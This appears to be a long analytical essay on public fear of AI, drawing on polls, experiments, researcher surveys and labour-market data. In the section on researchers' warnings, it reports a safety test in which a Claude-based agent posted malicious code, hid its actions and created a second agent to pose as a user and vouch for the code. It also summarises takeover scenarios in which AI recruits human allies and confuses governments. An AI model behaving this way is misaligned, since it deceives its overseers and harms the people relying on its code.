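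Loose answering probably explains more. Between 53% and 64% of respondents called each of the five predictions likely, including predictions that are in tension with each other, as we would expect if many people had no firm view and tended to say "somewhat likely" to whatever they read. The pollsters offered no "not sure" option for these predictions. On the previous question, about AI's overall effect on humanity, 13% had chosen that option and 47% expected a mostly negative effect. At least 6% of the sample therefore called the destruction of humanity likely without expecting AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative.

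People's tendency to agree with poll statements has limits. In May and June 2026, YouGov showed people five statements adapted from public figures, and majorities agreed with four. Only 22% agreed with the fifth, that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50% disagreed. That statement is also stronger than the one from October, because someone who sees a 60% chance that AI will destroy humanity can call that likely without agreeing that everyone will die. To estimate how many Americans firmly expected AI to destroy humanity, the 20% who answered "very likely" in October is therefore a safer figure than 53%.

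### Exponential growth bias

People who try to work out where AI is heading may still get it wrong, because most of us underestimate trends that keep doubling. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. In experiments that Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975, people saw the first few values of a fast-growing series, such as a pollution index, and guessed a later value by intuition. Often, two-thirds of them guessed less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

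People made the same error about a real danger, COVID-19. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, gave people several weeks of actual case counts and asked them to predict the number some weeks later. People tended to guess too low, though less so when they saw the counts as plain numbers instead of a graph.

To see how large the error can get, suppose the longest task AI can complete, measured in the hours a person would need, doubles every six months and has just gone from half an hour to one hour. Someone who extends that gain in a straight line adds half an hour every six months and expects 1 + n/2 hours after n half-years, while doubling gives 2ⁿ hours.

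| Years from now | Straight-line guess | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 | 3 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 | 4 hours | 64 hours |

After one year the forecast is off by only two hours. After three years, a person who expected AI to manage half a day's work finds it doing eight working days' worth. Updating the forecast after the first year helps only a little. A new line based on the latest gain, two hours, predicts 12 hours for year three, still less than a fifth of the true figure.

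The bias should make people worry too little about dangers that depend on AI's future abilities, so new models will repeatedly surprise them. Fear that begins with such a surprise would look like a reaction to present AI, even if the person could have anticipated the new ability. The bias should also make people underestimate AI's future benefits, so it could make their overall attitude either more positive or more negative.

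The prediction holds only if AI's abilities grow exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that measurements by METR, which tests AI systems, fit an S-shaped curve that has already passed its steepest point. If so, growth will slow, and a straight-line guess could even turn out too high. But METR's May 2026 test of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model showed little sign of slowing. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the result was already within the range that the median expert and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate forecasts) had predicted for 2026.

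The bias also affects only people who extrapolate from a trend, and the surveys of timelines suggest that much of the public does not. Underestimating growth should lead people to give late dates, but in 2018 the public expected human-level machines decades earlier than researchers did. People who study the numbers are more likely to underestimate progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated AI's progress on standard tests in 2021 and again in 2023, though caution, rather than this bias, could explain the error.

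There is little direct evidence about how the public extrapolates AI progress. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI "may be another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function", but supports this with figures on AI's growth, not an experiment on people. The August 2025 YouGov poll is more direct, because respondents compared AI with professionals on ten tasks, both now and in a decade. On average, the share who thought AI would be better in a decade was only ten percentage points higher than the share who thought it was better already. The share rose from 29% to 44% for creating software, from 16% to 23% for driving and from 11% to 16% for therapy. In an earlier YouGov poll, 16% also expected AI to be better at therapy within a decade, so that expectation had not changed while AI improved.

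Such modest expectations fit the bias, but people may instead believe that therapy needs a human, however capable AI becomes. The respondents also weren't shown a trend to extend. A proper test would copy the COVID-19 experiment by showing people AI's past results, as numbers for some and as a graph for others, asking them to predict next year's results, and comparing their predictions with what AI then does.

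## Where the public gets its picture of future AI

Few people work out AI's future from its past results, so most must take their picture of it from someone else. The source they name is film. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew Research Center, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that a "notable share" of the typed answers about AI's risks mentioned *The Terminator*, in which machines wage war on humanity, or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer kills its crew. Yam gave no figure, but only 17% of the people who rated AI's risks as high wrote about control, so the share was probably small. People had a picture of AI turning on its makers decades before they could use it. Yam had not seen *2001* but knew what goes wrong in it, and she could not remember any feature film about a sinister smartphone.

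### Does fiction cause the fear?

Many people in Britain had come across the idea of machines overpowering humans years before ChatGPT. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK and showed those who had heard of AI eight short "narratives", four hopeful and four frightening. One was that AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us". The survey found that 44% had come across this idea in the media or in conversation, 45% were concerned about it, and 30% thought it likely to come true, while 16% thought it unlikely. The idea that people would rely too much on machines, which would replace them in jobs and relationships, was more familiar (55%) and concerned more people (51%).

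These figures don't show that fiction caused the concern, because people could have heard the same ideas on the news. When Cave and colleagues asked how respondents would describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the answers mentioned robots, but only 14 of 622 people mentioned fiction. Six of those named the film *A.I.* and two named *The Terminator*. Respondents also didn't just adopt the tone of what they read. The researchers wrote the description of AI as "the perfect friend" as a hope, but it concerned 30% and excited only 11%. Presumably, people can also tell when a frightening story is far-fetched.

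Interviews with 60 students in non-technical subjects in Budapest suggest that science fiction gives many people a vivid image of AI disaster without convincing them that it is coming. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked the students what terrible future they could imagine and, separately, what they expected to happen. Fifty mentioned science fiction unprompted. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." But only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most believed that it exaggerates real problems, and they put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. The students found good futures much harder to describe, and many mentioned only better healthcare or robots that do the dishes.

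Half of the interviews took place before ChatGPT's release and half after. In the later ones, students relied less on films and more on their own use of AI, and they talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. Some, however, took the chatbot's fluency as a sign that the films might have been right, so a current ability made a fictional picture of AI believable. The study interviewed only 30 university students in each round, so it can't show how common this reaction is.

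In Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe an experiment that tested the influence of fiction more directly. They asked 1,000 Americans for their views on autonomous weapons. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no difference. Half of the respondents first had to say which of several science fiction films and series they had seen, which should have brought those stories to mind. This had no overall effect either, but the most devoted science fiction viewers, who already opposed the weapons more than others, opposed them even more strongly after the reminder. Carpenter concludes that campaigners are channelling public concern about these weapons, not manufacturing it.

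In the experiment, reminding people of films added little to most people's fear, but this can't show what they would think if they had grown up without those films. The difference between fans and everyone else is also hard to interpret, because people who already worry about technology may be drawn to stories about it.

### What the news adds

Surveys often fail to separate fiction from news. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) mentions one in which 58% of respondents got information about AI from films, television and social media, a category that combines the two. The same paper describes an analysis of *New York Times* articles that found more optimism than pessimism about AI over the years. That analysis predates ChatGPT, and it measured tone. A pessimistic article could have been about a biased hiring program or about human extinction, so we can't tell from the result how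 much of the coverage was about present harms and how much was about future ones.

Bory and colleagues (2025), whose work Vicsek and Pinter discuss, separate "strong" narratives, about superintelligence and conflict between humans and machines, from "weak" ones, about systems that already exist. They argue that the strong ones are disproportionately common. Nearly all the worst futures the Budapest students imagined were strong narratives. Even so, Americans don't seem to feel that they hear too much about AI. According to Yam, 36% think people describe its importance about right, and another 36% think people understate it.

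### Warnings from researchers and company leaders

A few of the people who project AI's progress for a living have warned the public about its dangers. In May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which today's AI is built (Goudarzi, 2023).

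In November 2026 Hinton hosted three evenings of public lectures in Toronto by Paul Christiano, who helped invent the practice of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in charge and pursue their own goals, and an ordinary person or Donald Trump would have as little chance of stopping them as an ordinary person has of stopping the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). A week later he put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within that year at perhaps a third unless the industry slows down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also thinks no single current method has better than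 even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Christiano extrapolated his forecast from what AI has already done. He said he changed his view partly because systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He also described a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When people got in its way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the code. A listener who had never heard of the test might have come away fearing future AI entirely because of what present AI did.

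Hinton's argument depends less on recent events. He compared people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult, and said nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. Christiano also explained why people might not notice in time. An AI that resisted control could recruit human allies and set others against each other. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he says a person on the street would not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company.

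Most people can't check a claim like this, so they have to decide whom to trust. It is unclear how many have taken their fears from such warnings. The British respondents who thought computers might overpower us answered years before the 2023 statement, although Stephen Hawking and other famous people had already warned about AI. The Americans who in 2018 expected human-level machines to arrive decades sooner than researchers did can't have got their dates from the typical researcher.

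### What most AI researchers worry about

The typical researcher also worries about different things from Christiano and Hinton. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people who had published AI research. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of answers, and aligning AI with human values or controlling it for another 4.0%. Together with answers about superintelligent or sentient AI, human disempowerment and unspecified safety fears, these make up at most 12%.

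This measures priority, not how likely the researchers think extinction is. The survey also had a response rate of only 7.6% and ran in June and July 2024, before reasoning models arrived, as Tech Brew (2025) points out. The mathematical results Christiano cited came more than two years later, and some of these researchers may have changed their minds since.

Researchers' fears about AI do vary with what they expect of it. About half agreed that AGI, which the survey left undefined, is inevitable. Only about 5% of that half worried most about existential risk or alignment, though this was more than the 1% among those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were much more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%).

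Researchers are much more positive than the public about AI overall. Among researchers, 9% thought its risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% in a survey of the UK public. Pew Research Center found a similar gap in the United States between the public and about 1,000 experts. Yam told 80,000 Hours that 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, while 15% of the experts and 43% of the public expected it to harm them. Many of the experts work in the industry, and people who thought AI harmful might have left it or never joined. The two groups agree more about policy. Similar shares of each want more control and regulation, according to Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

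People can be optimistic about AI's benefits and still see its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Given a checklist of harms, respondents to their own survey chose the same top three as the UK public: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

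The biggest difference is over the erosion of human abilities and connections, the fear that Americans volunteer most often. Of those who told Pew why they rated AI's risks as high, 27% named it. Only 2.3% of the researchers named the loss of skills, and adding overuse and uncritical use still brings the total to under 9%. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Yam and talks mostly to people in the field, said this answer surprised him most. The two surveys asked different questions, but a gap this large makes it unlikely that the public learned this fear from AI researchers, and teachers and parents can see for themselves when a child stops writing essays.

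### The charge that fear of future AI is manufactured

Some critics think that companies and their allies have created, or at least inflated, the fear of future AI. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, made a version of this argument in 2021 when he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype. He was objecting to critics who accept a promoter's account of what a technology can do and only change the tone from excitement to alarm. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the idea to Cory Doctorow's example of Meta. Meta benefits when people believe that it can control minds, so critics who warn that its advertising is irresistible help promote it to advertisers.

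The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises Vinsel's later complaint that academics who denounce the harms of technology tend to study the latest fashionable invention, which few people use yet, and neglect technologies that are hurting people now. Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* makes a similar criticism of a documentary that puts the direst predictions first, saying it absorbs the panic without investigating it.

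In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further and argue that "AI" itself is a marketing term for a collection of different automated systems. In their view, people who promise that AI will save the world and people who warn that it will end the world share a mistaken belief in its power, and both draw attention away from what companies are doing with it, such as replacing workers with inferior software.

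Bender had made part of this case two years earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" It cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues about the risks of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but accused it of "fearmongering and AI hype". They said it ignored exploited workers, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that describing software as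 a mind makes people trust it too much and hides the responsibility of the companies that built it.

The charge is that the warnings sell AI, exaggerate what it can do, and draw attention away from present harm. Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others.

#### Do the warnings sell AI?

A product that might end the world sounds powerful, so warning about it can also advertise it. Vice, introducing an interview with Vinsel, says predictions of ruin are what people tell you "when they're selling something". Company heads signed the 2023 statement. The pause letter's commercial side was less obvious. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of Stochastic Parrots, says the letter's view of AI benefits the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Elon Musk, who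 signed the letter, launched a rival AI company the same year.

But some of the people who give these warnings have no AI to sell, and some ask for things that would hurt sales. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen, wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft. He thinks that would take months and possibly a year. People without products can still gain from fear. The AI Safety Foundation's page for *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, for example, also asks for donations.

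Warnings also invite regulation, which companies usually resist, though a large company may welcome rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

The UCL survey offers a little evidence on whether fear of AI is mainly a sales pitch. If it were, we might expect researchers in companies to express more fear than those in universities. Karanam, who coded most of the answers, reports that the share most worried about existential risk was about the same in both groups. Company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries *too much* about AI. But they don't write their employers' advertising, and the survey didn't test how warnings affect buyers. A proper test would show customers or investors a company's warning and measure whether they then wanted more of its product.

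#### Do they exaggerate?

In 2023 Gebru and colleagues described the "human-competitive intelligence" in the pause letter as imagined. The mathematics that AI produced in 2026 makes that objection out of date for at least one kind of intellectual work, but it doesn't show that AI will pursue its own goals or defeat attempts to stop it. Christiano's 10% is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, so critics can fairly ask what it is based on. The critics' point about language also still holds, because people can trust a capable system too much and can blame it for decisions its makers took.

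A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a warning false, but it matters most when the speaker's word is the only evidence. Listeners have reason to discount an executive's unsupported remark that the next model could be dangerous, but they can check the UK test of the Claude agent without trusting Christiano.

#### Do they distract from present harm?

The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from more urgent problems is the one researchers have tested most directly. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part in the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and came to regret it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he calls vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" for those problems. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at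 least one survey should ask. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, which showed headlines to ordinary readers, found no such distraction.

The experiment studied readers, but the critics are also concerned about governments and funders. A government has a limited number of officials, and a foundation that funds research on superintelligence can't spend the same money on exploited workers. Warnings about future AI could change how these institutions allocate staff and money, even if readers remain as worried about deepfakes as before.

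The warnings probably did not create most of the public's fear, because the fears people volunteer are often different. Two years after the extinction statement, Americans who rated AI's risks as high still wrote more often that it erodes human abilities and connections than that people may lose control of it. The warnings can hardly explain why so many people think AI is making them lazy, though they may have made a loss of control seem more credible to the minority who name it.

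## Fear of losing work to AI

Job loss, the most common worry in the Public Record, is the fear about AI that data can test best, because governments count jobs and layoffs every month. Most Americans expect AI to reduce jobs, at least in the country as a whole. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of US adults in a June 2026 survey thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. The rise was steepest among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about job opportunities without naming a period, the share who expected a decrease rose even faster, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

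King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) describes an April survey of 2,000 British adults, in which 57% thought AI would destroy far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment. About one in five thought this would happen fast enough to cause civil unrest.

### One's own job and everyone else's

Far fewer people are worried about their own job. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. Two other American studies asked workers about their own prospects and about other people's. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, analyses its survey of more than 1,500 workers in *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*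 draws on surveys of about 1,300 heads of household in December 2024 and December 2025.

| Survey | Own work | Jobs more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 30% of employed adults are concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 70% of adults expect fewer job opportunities |
| King's College London, April 2026 | 38% of workers worry about AI replacing their own job | 57% of the public expect widespread unemployment |
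| EIG | 24% of workers see AI as a threat to their career | 42% see it as a threat to jobs in general |
| Boston Fed, December 2025 | 10% of workers worry about losing their job to AI | 60% expect AI layoffs or fewer workers in their industry |

The two columns are compatible. If AI removed one job in ten, everyone who had expected fewer jobs would be right, and nine in ten workers would still keep theirs. A 60-year-old can also expect heavy job losses over 20 years and still plan to retire from their present job. But part of the gap probably exists because people tend to think they are safer than others. In the British survey, 60% thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, while only 27% thought it had harmed their own.

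Worry about one's own job is also growing, though from a low level. In the Boston Fed surveys it doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%. Among people with doctorates, it rose from zero in 2024 to 14% in 2025. That rise could reflect AI starting to do expert work, but a survey of this size includes few people with doctorates. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of employed people concerned about their own job was 24% in 2023, 21% in 2025 and 30% in 2026.

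Much of the wider fear starts from a belief about the present. In Britain, 32% of the public said that AI's main effect on jobs is already to replace workers, and 47% expected it to be in five years. If the 32% are all among the 47%, about two-thirds of those who expect AI to be replacing workers in 2031 think it is doing so now. Employers disagree: 12% said that AI mainly replaces workers, and 56% that it mainly assists them. But employers have reason to play down replacement, and 22% told King's College London that they had already cut roles or reduced hiring because of AI.

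### A one-in-five chance

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) draws on six surveys run in the United States between December 2024 and March 2026. Of about 25,100 respondents, roughly 7,500 used generative AI at work. Generative AI produces text, images and other content, as chatbots do. On average, workers estimated that they had a 20% chance of losing their job to it within two years. Only the March 2026 survey included this question for people who did not use AI at work, so the figure for workers as a whole depends heavily on a single month.

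Taken literally, the 20% figure means that AI would take 32 million of the roughly 160 million US payroll jobs over two years, or about 1.3 million a month. US employers laid off 1.6 million people for all reasons combined in September 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

Few workers gave an estimate close to the average. Roughly half put their risk below 5% (53% of those who didn't use AI at work and 40% of those who did). The average is higher because a minority gave very high estimates, including the 10% of AI users who put their risk above 50%.

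Naming AI in the question may have raised workers' estimates of their risk. Hartley and colleagues mention a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which workers in 2024 estimated a 13% chance of losing their job within a year for any reason, which amounts to about 24% over two years. If both surveys are right, workers attribute most of their risk to AI. That is hard to believe when most of them haven't seen anyone lose a job to it. In Anthropic's interviews, only 4% of Claude users had seen this happen.

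### Comparing exposed occupations with the rest

To find out whether the fear had come true, Hartley and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which measures how much more one group changed than another after some event. Suppose job postings for accountants fell by 20% after the release of ChatGPT, and postings for roofers by 15%. High interest rates or a weak economy could explain the 15%, since they affect both trades. The extra five percentage points are the estimated effect of AI. This works only if postings for both trades would have changed by the same percentage without ChatGPT.

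The study compared about 85 groups of occupations instead of two, and gave each a "dose" of AI. The dose came from an earlier rating of how far a language model could halve the time an occupation's tasks take without making the work worse. In simplified form, the equation was:

outcome = usual level in the occupation + general level that month + β × (dose × after November 2022) + error

The number β measures how much more the outcome changed in occupations with a higher dose after ChatGPT became available. To make β easier to interpret, Hartley and colleagues converted the dose into the share of workers expected to use AI in each occupation. They didn't use the actual share because firms in trouble may push their staff to adopt AI, and the method would then count cuts with another cause as effects of AI.

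For every ten additional percentage points of expected AI use, job postings fell by 2.7% and the share of workers who became unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points, from a normal level of about 1.1%. Both changes are in the direction people fear, but neither is statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them.

This kind of null result rules out effects of AI above a certain size, but smaller ones remain possible. Here the data rule out a fall in postings of more than about 8% and a rise in the monthly unemployment figure of more than about 0.37 points for every ten points of expected use. Hartley and colleagues conclude that nothing close to the large-scale displacement discussed in public debate has happened, and they are right insofar as exposed occupations have not collapsed.

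The test could still have missed smaller losses. An extra 0.37 points a month adds up to about nine job losses per 100 workers over two years. Workers in the more exposed half of occupations put their own risk at 21%, compared with 16% in the less exposed half, and the test might have missed a real difference of that size. The method also compares occupations only with each other, so it would miss losses that affected all of them equally. It also groups new graduates with people who have 20 years' experience. The postings data end in February 2025 and the unemployment data in November 2025, so none of these results reflect the models of 2026.

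One check was more worrying. When the researchers used a measure of exposure from Anthropic, postings fell by a statistically significant 11% for every ten points of expected use. They distrust this result because Anthropic's measure draws largely on how people already use AI, which brings back the problem of struggling firms that adopt AI to save money. Their objection is fair, but they also conclude that the null results hold under an alternative measure of exposure, which is true only of the results for job losses. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that measures of exposure disagree with one another, and that the most exposed occupations could change as AI does.

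### Does using AI calm people or frighten them?

People who use AI at work estimate a 25% chance of losing their job to it, on average, compared with 18% among people who don't. Among users, ten more hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even after Hartley and colleagues accounted for age, education and broad occupation. They suggest that workers who use AI learn how much of their job it can do.

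Other surveys find the reverse, with more concern among people who do not use AI. Anthropic's Public Record found that 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who did not use AI at all. EIG found that workers who used no AI tools were 31 percentage points more likely than users to call AI a threat to jobs in general.

The findings may conflict because they concern different people's jobs. Hartley and colleagues asked people about their own, while the Public Record asked about job loss as one of 20 possible harms from AI. Perhaps using AI makes people more afraid for their own jobs and less afraid for everyone else's. The EIG survey suggests this is at most part of the explanation, because non-users were also more likely than users to see a threat to their own career, although the gap shrank from 31 points to 18.

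The form of the answer probably matters more. EIG made workers choose whether AI was a threat to their career, an opportunity, or neither. A programmer might see a one-in-four chance that AI will cost them their job and a good chance that it will otherwise double their output and pay. They could reasonably choose "opportunity", and would then appear unworried in EIG's survey while raising the average in the other study. Users may think job loss is more likely than non-users do and still worry about it less, because they also see more to gain.

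#### Who adopts AI

People who use AI already differed from those who don't before they started using it. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports that AI users are more likely to already have good jobs, and in the EIG survey 72% of workers who earned more than $50,000 used AI, compared with 49% of those in rural areas. Someone with a secure, well-paid job has less reason to worry about losing it, whatever the cause. Workers were also more likely to fear AI if they were dissatisfied with their career, thought good jobs were hard to find or felt that America no longer values hard work. Together, these beliefs accounted for nearly half of the differences in worry that EIG's model could explain, more than AI use did and far more than age, income, party and other characteristics.

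AI users are less worried than non-users, and the gap would probably be wider if we compared only people with the same education. In the Public Record, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than people who had not gone beyond high school, and other surveys show that better-educated people use AI more.

Workers who don't use AI may also have slightly more reason to worry than those who do. Revell (2026), in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, reports Gallup data in which 62% of laid-off workers were non-users. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that 45% of all workers used AI for their jobs in May 2026. Non-users were therefore 55% of all workers, and only slightly overrepresented among those laid off.

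None of these surveys followed the same people as they began to use AI, so we can't separate the effect of using it from the differences between users and non-users. Fear could also be the cause of longer hours of use rather than the result, since a worker who is afraid of being replaced has a good reason to practise.

#### What people use it for

Fear also varies with what people use AI for. When Hartley and colleagues divided users into a more fearful and a less fearful half, 49% of the less fearful used AI for writing, compared with 34% of the more fearful. The more fearful were more likely to use it for technology design (19% against 13%) and programming (17% against 13%). The researchers' explanation is that someone who has AI draft an email gets their own work done faster, while someone who watches it write a program sees it do the core of their job.

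Figures for individual occupations suggest that workers' sense of risk depends more on how much of their job a task makes up than on the task itself. Secretaries and lawyers are both among the most frequent users of AI for writing, but secretaries who use AI put their risk at 28%, compared with 11% for lawyers who use it. Producing documents is a large part of a secretary's job, while a lawyer also has to appear in court and take responsibility for legal advice. The surveys included only 26 secretaries and 69 lawyers, so these averages are weak evidence.

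The Boston Fed asked workers who had some exposure to AI whether it had made them more productive, and found that those in the middle were the most afraid of losing their job. Of those who neither agreed nor disagreed, 21% were worried, compared with about 6% of those who strongly agreed and about 6% of those who strongly disagreed. Workers who strongly disagreed had generally not handed any tasks over to AI. Those in the middle had usually given it some of their tasks with little benefit, and they were also the most likely to say that their employer now expected an unmanageable amount of work.

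This pattern could help reconcile the surveys. Fear would rise as AI starts to take over parts of a job and fall again for people who learn to do more with it, so a survey's result would depend on which kind of user it included. But the workers who strongly agreed made up only 6% of the group, or at most about 80 people. Feeling productive also doesn't guarantee that a worker will keep their job. If one programmer can now do the work of two, the firm may dismiss the other, or it may take on more projects and keep both.

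### The jobs that AI may already have cost

Young people looking for their first job have the strongest evidence for their fear. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month, up to June 2026. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%.

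The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and much less because they dismissed them, so it can exist alongside the null result for job losses. A firm can cut its yearly graduate hiring from ten to five without laying anyone off. Survey questions about losing a current job don't measure the risk of not being hired either.

Whether AI caused the gap is uncertain. Several facts suggest that it did. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly helps people do the work themselves. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the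 payroll records do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that they cannot yet answer the question definitively. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, takes a similar view, that AI's effect on total employment is probably small but that it may be partly to blame for new graduates' difficulties.

Layoffs that companies blame on AI are few by comparison. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 of them between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, or 0.3% of all US layoffs in a typical month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It could also be too high, because executives who overhired in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI made those workers unnecessary.

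The number of job cuts blamed on AI also varies more than changes in AI's abilities can explain. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, recorded 38,579 such cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October, though AI did not become worse at office work in between. Goldman, using a model that also tries to capture lost hiring, estimated in June that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. Construction work linked to data centres employed 319,000 more people than its normal trend would predict, but these jobs end when the buildings are finished and would be of little use to graphic designers who have been laid off.

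Surveying workers gives a higher figure for job losses from AI than counting announcements. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 employed adults, in which about 3% of workers had lost a job to AI between 2023 and 2026, while 6% had found jobs that AI created. The survey therefore left out people who had lost a job to AI and were still looking for another. In the Gallup data, by contrast, only 1% of laid-off workers gave AI or automation as the reason. That may be too low, since "restructuring" on a dismissal letter could cover many reasons, including AI.

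#### The November 2026 jobs report

The latest US job figures can be interpreted in several ways. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the number of jobs fell by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 people. One economist called the report "awesomely strong" and another called it "shockingly weak".

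The biggest job losses were in leisure and hospitality (31,000), transport and warehousing (13,000) and government (12,000), while AI is best at office work. Someone who already fears AI might still see its effect in the missing 96,000 jobs. New claims for unemployment benefit had been at their lowest level on record a few weeks earlier. Few people are losing jobs, but few employers are hiring, which hurts people looking for work with or without AI. National totals therefore can't show how much of the young workers' trouble AI has caused.

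### Is the fear mistaken, early or reasonable?

As a forecast, an average 20% chance of losing work to AI within two years is almost certainly too high. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimates that AI will displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition to AI, which is far more than it has displaced so far. But today's unemployment rate can't refute the belief that AI will mean fewer jobs in 20 years, and people can hold that belief without thinking that AI has eliminated many jobs yet.

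Goldman's economists think the fear is early because companies put off automation layoffs while business is good and make them in a recession. As historical evidence, Lichtenberg reports that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never recovered. If AI follows the same course, a low number of layoffs in a healthy economy is poor evidence that jobs are safe. The argument's weakness is that it can explain every year with few layoffs as a delay, so only a recession will test it.

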